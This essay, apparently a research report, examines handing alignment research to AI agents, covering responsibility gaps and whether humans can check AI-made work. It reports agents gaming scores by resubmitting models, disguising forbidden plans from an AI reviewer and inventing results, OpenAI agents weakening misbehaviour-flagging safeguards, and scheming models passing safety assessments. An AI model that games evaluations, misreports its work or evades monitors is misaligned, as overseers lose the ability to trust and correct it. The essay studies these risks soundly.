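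Epoch AI's test makes it harder to explain the agents' record only by whether progress could be measured. The gain was measured numerically, as in the August experiment, but the agents still fell far short. One difference is that Chen and colleagues' agents could make progress by adapting remedies from the literature, while Epoch AI's agents had to find something the literature did not contain. A score may help agents most when they can raise it with known methods.

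Designing the score is a separate skill, which belongs to the conceptual side of alignment research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new results from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI for METR's researchers to judge. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

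These abilities are improving, though. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while it had rated models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The models that Kirgis and colleagues tested are also no longer the strongest. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but it was uncertain.

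For now, the evidence supports using agents to search for answers to alignment questions when people have set the questions and can score the answers. There is much less evidence that agents can decide which questions are worth asking, recognise that an approach has failed, or say what would count as an answer. An autonomous alignment plan would depend on all three judgements.

### How much developers already rely on agents

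Agents have become part of ordinary research work at leading AI companies. *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), an issue of Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, reported that the vast majority of people Clark met at these companies wrote code entirely through AI systems. They also increasingly had AI write the tests and check the code.

The Decoder reports that in early June 2026 Anthropic made the stronger claim that people were responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. That figure depends heavily on what counts as a decision. An agent that spends two days on a question can make hundreds of choices about what to try next, while the person who picked the question made only one. Anthropic also said Claude could handle the incremental work between major shifts in approach, which leaves the shifts themselves to people.

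OpenAI reported that the median member of its research organisation used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 by October. Emberson finds the growth rate stated in the title of *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The agents do not always succeed, and their reliability depends on the task. The estimates below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and count only tasks that agents completed without human help.

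| Task | Period in 2026 | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Watching training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models and serves them to users | August to mid-October | 25% |
| Research tasks that would take a person two to four hours | March, then October | 23%, then 46% |
| Research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | March, then October | 13%, then 35% |

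OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents over the year, so the rise in the success rate does not measure ability alone. If researchers learned which tasks agents do well and assigned more of those, the rate would go up even with the same model. The figures also cover AI research in general, and the rate for alignment work could be higher or lower. OpenAI's tally of human work on safety and alignment also rose, by 77% between January and September, which the company attributes to new hires, staff moving into the area and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident.

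A controlled comparison gives a better idea of how much newer models speed people up. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, or about 1.8 times as fast.

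The evidence is harder to interpret for a whole company. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

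### Cheating and false reports

Agents can also waste researchers' time, or do worse, if they misreport what they have done. Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor look for cheating in the records of all 1,601 methods that their Opus 4.8 agents tried, and confirmed it in 39 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope that random variation would give it a higher score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases an agent built training data to imitate a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating.

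Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked. The true rate of cheating could be higher than 2.4%, because another copy of Opus 4.8 did the final checking and might have missed well-hidden cheating. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more focused on its score could tamper with the scoring or select favourable runs.

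Opus 4.8 behaved somewhat differently on the open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues read the run records and found no significant reward hacking. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them when the experiments did not support them. Five times, a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result, and each time the lead agent, which was instructed to double-check, caught the error before the final draft. The papers were poor, but the agents reported their negative findings openly.

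OpenAI's models have shown similar faults. In its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, which describes the model's tests and risks, OpenAI acknowledges that the model sometimes cheats, as Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. OpenAI described a problem closer to alignment research in an incident report of 20 October 2026. According to EconoTimes, two of OpenAI's internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI.

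## Whether delegation transfers or abandons human responsibility

The two OpenAI agents that weakened safeguards were responsible for the change in that they made it, but few people would say they owe anyone an apology. "Responsible" has at least four senses, and delegation affects each differently.

A person or thing can be responsible for an outcome by causing it, as a storm is responsible for a power cut. A person can also be responsible for something by being in charge of it, as a lifeguard is responsible for a beach. A person is answerable for a decision if they have the duty and ability to explain and justify it to those it affects. They are blameworthy if others may justly blame them for what happened, and liable if the law can punish them or make them pay compensation.

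Causation, blame and liability often go together, but they need not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it. Liability can also exist without blame. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) notes that some kinds of legal liability require only fairly simple causal control, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

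The table compares three delegates who each make a mistake, and lists who is responsible in each sense.

| Sense | A surgeon's assistant leaves a swab in a wound | A hired engineer wrongly advises that a wall can come down | An AI system wrongly rates a new model as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing the outcome | The assistant, and the surgeon by assigning the job | The engineer, and the homeowner by acting on the advice | The AI, and the people who acted on its rating |
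| Holding the task | The assistant, under the surgeon's direction | The engineer, who also chooses the method | The AI, for as much of the work as people gave it |
| Answerability | Both | The engineer for her calculations, the homeowner for choosing her | People only |
| Blame or liability | Either or both, depending on who was careless | Usually the engineer, unless the homeowner hid something from her | People only, if anyone |

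When one person delegates work to another, both are answerable for it. If a surgeon lets an assistant finish an operation and the assistant leaves a swab in the patient, the assistant has to explain the mistake and the surgeon has to explain the decision to delegate. An engineer hired by a homeowner takes on more of the responsibility, because the homeowner cannot check her calculations, but he still has to explain to the neighbours why he hired her. An AI can take over a whole task without becoming answerable for it, because although it can produce an explanation, it has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages.

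A company that delegates to an AI still has a duty to explain its decisions, but it may lose the ability to do so if nobody there understands the work behind them.

### The argument that nobody answers

The argument that delegation abandons responsibility has four steps:

1. A person can answer for a decision only if they understand it and have control over it.
2. Delegating research to AI removes both the understanding and the control.
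3. An AI cannot answer in people's place.
4. So nobody answers for decisions that depend on the research.

Philosophers worked out most of this argument for other machines. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, used the title phrase for a growing class of machine actions that nobody controls enough to take responsibility for. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asked who should stand trial. Both wrote long before AI systems did alignment research, and their reasoning applies to it only in part.

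### How much understanding and control people need

In *Responsibility without consciousness*, Lacey (2015) traces a form of the requirement of understanding and control back to Aristotle and finds it at the core of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's work. In this version, people are answerable for their actions if they have the capacity to grasp the relevant considerations and to direct their own behaviour.

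Matthias is stricter, requiring that a responsible person actually know the facts surrounding the action and be able to choose freely among alternatives based on those facts. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for the loss, because the technician could neither see the hole nor react in time.

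The difference between having knowledge and being able to get it matters a great deal for delegation. Greenberg, in *What does it say about me*, describes a doctor who prescribes a drug to a patient with an allergy because she neglected to ask about allergies. She did not know about the allergy but could easily have found out, which makes this a typical case of negligence. People can also be responsible because of control they had earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens but is still responsible for having chosen to drink and drive.

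The weaker requirement is more plausible. Failing to understand an AI's research does not by itself relieve a person of responsibility for it. Their responsibility depends on whether they could have understood the research or declined to rely on it.

### What delegation takes away

Matthias explains the loss of control by comparing learning machines with ordinary ones. An operating manual describes what a machine will do, so it gives the operator control and, with it, responsibility. Someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode. But nobody can write a complete manual for a machine that changes its own behaviour as it learns. For example, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in a building might strand an executive for half an hour and make him miss an important meeting.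 The manufacturer could not have predicted this, although Matthias grants that it might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning.

AI research agents resemble the elevator in some ways. In the August 2026 experiment, for example, no person chose each method the agents tried. But an elevator's mistake takes effect immediately, while a research finding usually has no effect until someone uses it. A company can therefore still decide whether to act on a result, even after losing control over how the AI reached it.

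Sparrow argues that this sort of control may not be enough. A fighter pilot might decide when to fire while relying on an AI that sorts radar signals into friend and foe and displays them as icons. If the AI labels a friendly aircraft as an enemy, the pilot makes the final decision based on a classification they had no time to check. Sparrow doubts that the pilot is then responsible for the result.

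Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can be "in the loop" without being in control, for instance if their only job is to press a button by reflex when a light goes on. They set out two conditions a system must meet to be under what they call "meaningful human control."

The tracking condition requires a system to be demonstrably and verifiably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This means that if the facts or the reasons had been different, the system would have changed its behavior appropriately. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but people who examined it found that it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would therefore have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

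The equivalent test for a safety assessment is whether the AI would have reached a different verdict if the new model had been scheming. If it would have approved a scheming model with the same test scores, it has made the same kind of mistake as the wolf detector. Developers can look for this by having the AI assess deliberately misaligned models, but they can't be sure that a real schemer would look like these.

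The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, including the possible effects of using it. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only half of the condition, so there is a responsibility gap.

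An AI company could easily end up in the same position. Its researchers may know where the AI tends to go wrong but think the release is the managers' decision, while the managers accept that the decision is theirs but believe the AI's assessment is sound. Requiring managers to review every assessment would not be enough if they don't know where the AI tends to go wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about military procedures, which can require a commander to evaluate an autonomous weapon without giving the commander the knowledge to do it.

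Their account nevertheless weakens the claim that delegating research removes control. A system can meet both conditions without people directing each step or even being present. Delegation does remove meaningful control if nobody can verify what the AI's conclusions respond to, or if no single person both understands the AI well enough and knows that they will have to answer for using it.

### Whether an AI could answer instead

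Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the weapon itself should stand trial. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and the weapon may have learned things the programmers could not predict. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer accepted some risk, as officers do when they order artillery fire. But an artillery shell doesn't pick its own target, and Sparrow thinks that the more a weapon makes its own choices, the less fair it is to blame the officer for them.

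Sparrow also rejects holding the weapon itself responsible, because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment and punishment requires suffering. People would have to take that suffering seriously enough to feel that they had seriously wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough decisions of their own to escape their commanders' control but do not understand enough to be responsible themselves.

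The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the objection that there would be nobody suitable to punish. But an AI could also be unable to answer for its work for reasons unrelated to suffering. According to Sparrow, the relatives of someone killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and why it happened. An AI might give excellent reasons, perhaps better than a manager's, and still leave the relatives with nobody who owes them anything. Its explanation is also of limited use if they suspect it misled people, since it could be doing so again.

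An AI cannot currently answer for a decision in people's place, but people may still answer for it. Sparrow looks for one individual responsible for the whole outcome. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that a military chain of command distributes responsibility among many people. A company could do something similar, with executives answering for the release schedule, a safety lead for the standard of evidence, and researchers for the tests. This works only if their responsibilities together cover the whole decision. If each person answers only for a small piece, there may be nobody who can explain why the pieces together justified a release.

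Sparrow's conclusion that using such weapons would be wrong also depends on the principle that someone must be responsible for each death in war. Outside war, people accept that some harms are nobody's fault. Matthias notes that societies share the cost of such accidents through taxes, insurance and other means. That would work poorly if a misaligned AI caused a catastrophe, because the loss might be too large for anyone to compensate.

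### Relying on experts

People also rely on one another's work without being able to check it, and research would be impossible otherwise. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that this is rational. A layperson can have good reason to believe something if they have good reason to think an expert has evidence for it, even if the layperson could never understand the evidence. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" beliefs.

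Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. The collaboration then split into five groups to analyse it, and one group's share took about 60 person-years. Among 300,000 interesting events, the groups found 47 with the particles they were looking for. No one person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

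If the physicists can reasonably put their names to that paper, a manager is not automatically at fault for signing a safety assessment that she could not have written. But Hardwig also describes conditions for sound reliance that AI research may not meet. A chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. Laypeople may refuse to defer to an expert who is biased or lying, but they often can't tell. The expert's peers are better able to tell because they can test the arguments themselves.

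In the physics collaboration, any author who doubted a number could ask the colleagues who had produced it. With an AI-written assessment, the chain may end with the AI, whose nearest peers are other AI systems or even copies of the same model. The AI might also be scheming, which is the kind of bad faith that Hardwig allows as a reason not to defer. He also admits that laypeople have no good way to choose when the best experts disagree, and experts often disagree on fuzzy questions about alignment.

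Hardwig's argument is about what it is rational to believe. A manager who relied on an AI for good reasons may deserve no blame if the AI was wrong, but someone still has to explain the decision to the people it harmed.

### Answering for the choice to delegate

A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this example to explain how people take responsibility for a way of deciding. They also discuss a harder case, in which modern aircraft have systems that steer them away from a collision faster than a pilot could. Before flying, the pilot is supposed to check that the system will allow them to do what they ought to do, or have someone else check. If the pilot skips this check and the system then prevents them from avoiding a crash, the pilot is responsible because they failed to check. If the pilot did everything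 they could and a designer had misunderstood the system, the designer may be responsible.

People who delegate alignment research answer for their choice of AI, the question they gave it, the checks they made and what they did with the result. They also answer for culpable ignorance, meaning ignorance they could and should have corrected. The AI's designers have a related duty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers must not make it unreasonably difficult for users to check a system.

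A company can't always excuse an AI's mistake by saying that nobody could have foreseen it. The particular mistake may have been unpredictable, but developers already know that research agents sometimes overstate their results or resubmit the same work in the hope of a better score. Matthias thinks that statistics don't help assign responsibility, because even if 97% of elevators perform almost perfectly, there is no guarantee that the next one will. He may be right about blame for a single unlucky failure. But anyone deciding whether to rely on an AI should find out how often it fails, and they are responsible for the decision if they rely on it anyway.

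People are also responsible for refusing help. Matthias describes a system that learned to recognise lung cancer cells and was intended for places without an experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make it very unlikely to miss a cancer. Matthias points out that a clinic with a human expert to confirm every diagnosis would not need the machine. If a clinic without one refuses to use the machine because nobody can vouch for the results, some patients will get no diagnosis.

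Similarly, suppose a company does not let AI systems search a new model for faults, then releases it with a dangerous fault that they would have found. Its wish to have humans do the research would be a weak excuse. The comparison with the clinic is limited, however, because the clinic did not cause its patients' cancer and cannot delay the disease, while a company with nobody able to check a safety assessment can delay the release. Whether delay would make people safer depends partly on what its competitors do, which is part of the argument from speed.

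### Overseers who take the blame without having control

Making sure that a person always answers for a system's failures can lead to a different injustice. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even though the operator barely controlled it. The operator becomes a **moral crumple zone**, absorbing the blame and protecting the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

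One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. He made a serious mistake, but the plane's design made it harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. The stall warning stopped when the nose was so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid, and it started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. Airbus already knew of the sensor problem and had begun to replace the sensors on other planes. American headlines still focused on the pilots.

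Under aviation certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. US regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. An AI company could set up its approvals similarly. If its procedure requires only that the AI submit each assessment to a manager, the procedure counts as working whenever she signs, even if she couldn't understand the assessment, and her signature makes it easy to blame her after an accident.

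Elish does not think every automated system has a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed instead of the technicians. The accidents became public only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the software, and the machine had given the technicians no sign of the overdose. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident gets immediate publicity, or when they could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it. A manager who doubted an assessment but signed it under pressure would be in the second situation.

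A company might try to close the responsibility gap by having someone agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the AI does. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that a person accept this responsibility in exchange for a prestigious office. The people harmed would then have someone to turn to, and perhaps someone to sue. But the agreement does not give the office-holder any control, so it cannot make them blameworthy for a mistake they had no way to prevent. If the company treats the agreement as a substitute for understanding the research, it has only chosen in advance who will take the blame for failures they could not control.

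### Deciding for people who never agreed

A few companies decide how much alignment research to delegate to AI and when the results are good enough, but a misaligned AI might harm people who may never use their products. Most of the people at risk have not consented to it, whereas a surgeon's patient normally consents to the operation and a homeowner chooses the engineer.

The philosophical accounts largely leave this problem open. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons but does not specify whose. They accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad goals, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. An AI company could therefore control its research agents and still use them to serve only its own interests. Tallinn and Ngo regard whom an AI should be aligned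 with and who should be held responsible for its behaviour as political questions, not technical ones.

Matthias's claim that society shares the burden of a machine's unavoidable errors depends partly on his assumption that society as a whole decides the benefits are worth the risk. Without such a decision, the company alone has chosen to risk other people's safety. Asking everyone for consent would be impractical, and governments already approve medicines and aircraft without asking each person affected. But regulators are supposed to answer to the public, while a company's safety lead answers to its executives, who answer to its owners. Reporting up this chain doesn't give the people outside the company who bear the risk any explanation. Proposals for legal liability and for audits of understanding are partly attempts to change this.

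### A signed assessment that proves wrong

In the earlier example, a company's AI estimates a 98% probability that a new model is not scheming. Suppose a manager signs the assessment without understanding how the AI reached that number. The company releases the model, which turns out to be scheming and hides a weakness in software it writes for a hospital. Thieves use the weakness to steal patients' records. The scheming alone would not prove the estimate wrong, since things with a 2% probability sometimes happen. But investigators find that the AI had counted many variations of one test as independent evidence, and that the evidence never justified anything close to 98%.

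Many parties helped cause the theft. The thieves committed it, the released model created the weakness, and the assessing AI made the error. The manager's signature was also a cause, because the company would not have released the model without it. The researchers' choice of tests and the executives' choice of schedule were causes too.

The tasks were divided less completely. The AI was supposed to compile the assessment, and the manager was supposed to decide on the release. Perhaps nobody had the task of checking whether the conclusion followed from the evidence, because the researchers thought the manager would do it and she thought the AI had. If so, the executives failed in their own task of making sure that somebody did.

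The manager is accountable for signing. If her only reason is that the AI had been reliable before, that explains why she trusted it but does not justify the conclusion. The researchers must explain their choice of tests and what they told her about the AI's weaknesses. The executives must explain why they accepted an assessment that no person had followed from beginning to end. They owe these explanations to the hospital and its patients as well as to the company's board. The AI's records may help investigators find the error, but the AI is not accountable for it.

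Blame depends on what each person could have known and done. If the manager could have asked for an explanation or an outside review but did not, she was negligent, like the doctor who failed to ask about allergies. If she told the executives that she could not judge the assessment and they ordered her to sign anyway, most of the blame is theirs. She might still deserve some for signing a review she knew she had not done. But a company that dismissed her and changed nothing else would be using her as a moral crumple zone. The researchers share the blame if they recognised that the AI tended to double count and kept quiet because the decision was not theirs.

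The law could divide the cost differently. Depending on the country, a court might make the company compensate the hospital without finding any individual at fault, or find that the company's contract with the hospital excluded such claims.

In the hardest version of the case, everyone was careful. The manager asked for an outside review and the reviewers were competent, but the error was too subtle for any of them to find. Nobody deserves blame for missing it. The executives would still have to tell the patients why they released the model when no one could properly check the reasoning, and saying that the AI had judged the model safe would not be enough.

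## Whether people can judge research they could not have done

A manager can justify relying on an AI's safety assessment only if she, or someone she can ask, can tell a good assessment from a bad one. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people usually can't do this for work they could not have done themselves. He thinks their own ignorance will be the main obstacle to handing over alignment research, and that a more expert AI would do little to remove it.

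### The client who does not understand the problem

Wentworth starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains at length that this is impossible, since no more than two lines on a flat sheet can be mutually perpendicular. The client takes him to mean that it is possible in principle.

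People who ask an AI to solve alignment would be in the client's position. They may ask for something incoherent or something that has little to do with what they need. A well-meaning expert might ignore the request and do what seems right, but could easily misjudge what the client wants. Or the expert and the client might each wrongly believe they have understood the other.

Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. The model produces the text that would probably follow such a question on the internet, rather than an estimate. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it is not trying to deceive anyone, so the boss trusts the answer. The boss knew to check for deception, but did not know that an answer could be worthless for another reason. Wentworth was writing about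 GPT-3, and developers have since trained models much more heavily to answer questions, so this mistake is dated. He expected at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment to spot it anyway, and thought that real failures would be subtler.

An ignorant client also has trouble choosing an expert. Wentworth quotes the investor Paul Graham, who argued that a company can't make its products beautiful just by hiring a great designer, because people without taste won't recognise one. AI developers face a similar problem when they choose which behaviour to train or prompt. If they can't tell expert reasoning from confident nonsense, and they reward answers that look expert to them, they will reward some of both.

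The most serious problem is that the client may not notice the failure. Engineers normally build something, see what goes wrong and fix it, but this doesn't work if nobody can see that anything is wrong.

Wentworth thinks buyers often miss faults in ordinary products. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he expects that if he researched almost anything in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, water bottle or refrigerator, he would find that it was worse than it needed to be in ways he had never noticed, and that he would gladly have paid for a better one. Because buyers don't notice such faults, manufacturers have little reason to correct them. A reader replied that researching popular products had mostly revealed clever features that no buyer would have thought of. A buyer can get a far better refrigerator than they could have made alone and still miss a fault in it.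 Missing a fault could matter much more in a safety assessment.

### Wentworth's remedy

Better software for delegating alignment research could prevent some mistakes. Wentworth recalls a story about a military aircraft whose flap and landing-gear levers were identical and side by side, so pilots kept retracting the wheels when coming in to land. The designer solved this by putting a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. But the designer had to know which mistake to prevent, and whoever designs the software would need to know how alignment research goes wrong.

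Wentworth therefore mainly advises the client to become more of an expert. He does not expect anyone to understand the alignment of much smarter AI properly before such AI exists, but he thinks partial understanding helps. A boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be more likely to question the language model's answer, though they still might not. The expertise also has to be the right kind. Someone who knows many techniques for correcting today's models may not know what to ask about a system on which those techniques no longer work.

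Some people who are much more hopeful about delegation give the same advice. In the online discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike's 2022 proposal, one commenter called helpful AI systems a significant part of their optimism about alignment. They also thought people should keep doing alignment research themselves, partly because skilled researchers are more likely to know what to look for in an AI's work.

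Following this advice takes human time. When the Princeton-led group tested agents on open-ended research, the reviewers who found the flaws in the agents' papers belonged to teams that had spent months on the same questions. If judging an AI's work always took that much preparation, delegation would save much less human time than its supporters hope.

### Why checking may be easier

The main reply to Wentworth is that people can check a solution without being able to produce it. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday examples. A Sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly confirm that a finished grid is correct. A team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but an ordinary user can soon tell whether the site works.

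In a review printed under Wentworth's essay, the reviewer agrees that a malicious AI could fool an ignorant client, but says Wentworth doesn't fully engage with the main hope of people who want to outsource alignment research, which is that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. The reviewer doesn't think this is mostly false, because then someone who had completely solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong solution.

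According to the reviewer, this hope depends on developers moving one step at a time and spending a long time reflecting on the AI's proposals. They would also need strong protection against superhuman deception and against an AI that had learned goals other than the ones they were trying to teach it. Nobody knew how to build that protection when the reviewer wrote. Training an AI to explain its work as clearly as possible might reduce misunderstandings, but people who know little about alignment would struggle to tell whether the training had worked for alignment research. A reckless company might also get a reckless plan from its own AI and carry it out.

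"Checking" can also mean either confirming a particular flaw or confirming that there are no flaws at all, which is a much larger task. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike considers a model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding every bug in so much code, but if another model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily decide whether it is real. A developer who wants to release a model needs something closer to confirmation that there are no flaws.

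The halting problem in computer science is an extreme example of how hard it can be to check work in general. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. The programmer can stick to programs they understand, while the checker must deal with whatever arrives. A checker can recover some of that advantage by rejecting any proposal too obscure to follow, but this gives no protection against one that seems clear and contains a hidden mistake.

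Learning how to check something can also take more work than producing it. In the discussion of Leike's proposal, one commenter argued that recognising a good encryption system, or a good attack on one, is easier than coming up with it. In reply, a critic guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption system, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that researchers had spent learning to recognise good encryption, including discovering the kinds of attack it has to withstand. Even then, nobody had proved AES secure. Recognising good work may well be easier once a field has done this groundwork, but alignment is a young field and much of that groundwork is missing. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* concludes that the advantage of grading research over generating it might be small.

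### Do convincing mistakes outnumber correct answers?

Leike's proposal had relied on people being able to recognise the best of a great many ideas. Critics in the discussion objected that an AI rewarded for proposals that look good to people is also rewarded for proposals that fool them. One commenter tried to put this in numbers. There are 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible strings of 10,000 binary digits. Suppose that 2<sup>1,000</sup> of them are coherent English, that 2<sup>200</sup> of those look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and that 2<sup>100</sup> of the promising ones are correct. The numbers are invented, but they show the structure of the argument:

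correct proposals / promising proposals = 2<sup>100</sup> / 2<sup>200</sup> = 1 / 2<sup>100</sup>

That is about one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Choosing proposals by how promising they look narrows the field to 2<sup>200</sup> and no further. Something else, such as an AI that tries to find the truth, has to account for the remaining factor of 2<sup>100</sup>.

More time for review would help, but perhaps not enough. The commenter guessed that 2<sup>300</sup> proposals might pass the brief checks made during training, and that 2<sup>250</sup> might still seem right to a leading researcher after a day's thought, 2<sup>200</sup> after a month and 2<sup>150</sup> after five years. On those figures, even after five years the wrong proposals would outnumber the correct ones by about 10<sup>15</sup> to one.

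A defender of delegation replied that the argument would also apply to human researchers. There are far more ways for a person to write something persuasive and wrong than something persuasive and right, yet people sometimes do good alignment research. The defender granted that much human alignment research is persuasive but bad, and suggested considering what capable, unscrupulous people would do instead of counting documents. If the review were short, such people would find it easier to fool the reviewer than to do good work, but if it were long and equally well-informed critics pointed out holes, good work would soon be easier.

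According to the critics, a researcher can observe how they reached an idea, and can often make their reasoning clear enough for colleagues to follow. An AI's reasoning may be so unlike a person's that it is easier for the AI to invent a readable explanation than to reason in a readable way. Another commenter added that people's proposals may contain honest mistakes, but are unlikely to have gone through a process that favours unsafe ideas that look safe. Carlsmith makes a related point about the claim that if people could ever have found a solution to alignment unaided, they must be able to recognise one. People evaluating a colleague's research usually have good evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right, but they may not have that evidence about an AI.

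The defender is right that the counts show very little. Almost every possible string of letters is gibberish, but people write sentences easily because they don't choose letters at random. Likewise, how likely an author is to produce a sound proposal depends on how that author works. An AI trained to imitate good researchers should make roughly the same mistakes they do, while one trained to win approval has an incentive to make mistakes that reviewers miss. Developers commonly use both kinds of training, so the critics' worry remains even though their counts don't establish it.

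In the same discussion, Leike took a middle position. He thought people probably could not reject every bad proposal unaided, but was optimistic that they could with AI assistance. He also pointed out that rejecting good proposals matters much less, because more computing power can produce more of them.

### What happens when bad proposals become more persuasive

A simple calculation shows why Leike was more concerned about accepting bad proposals than rejecting good ones. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 research proposals and 10% of them are sound. Reviewers pass 90% of the sound proposals and 20% of the unsound ones. They therefore pass 90 sound proposals and 180 unsound ones, so the share of approved proposals that are sound is

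90 / (90 + 180) = 1/3

These reviewers are useful because they raise the share of sound proposals from 10% to 33%, but two out of three proposals they approve are still unsound. If the unsound proposals become persuasive enough to pass 60% of the time, the reviewers approve 540 of them along with the same 90 sound ones, and the share falls to 90/630, or 14%, which is only slightly better than the 10% without review.

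| Unsound proposals that pass | Sound ones approved | Unsound ones approved | Share of approved proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| 20% | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |

Passing every sound proposal instead of 90% would help much less. If 20% of unsound proposals still got through, the share of passed proposals that are sound would rise only from 33% to 36%. A strict reviewer who passed 45% of the sound proposals and 2% of the unsound ones would raise it to 71%.

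The company might not notice the change from 20% to 60%. Its reviewers would approve 63% of the AI's proposals instead of 27%, and managers could easily conclude that the AI had become a better researcher, even though the number of sound proposals had not changed.

Reviewers can also be misled even if they are as careful as before. Carlsmith describes a detective who believes a suspect's alibi partly because few people could invent a story so detailed and consistent. A superintelligent suspect could, so the same details would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a reviewer may have learned from years of reading human papers that a thorough discussion of objections usually means careful work. That inference becomes unreliable once an AI can write a thorough discussion for any conclusion. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies ways of supervising AI, worries that models will become convincing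 faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to verify.

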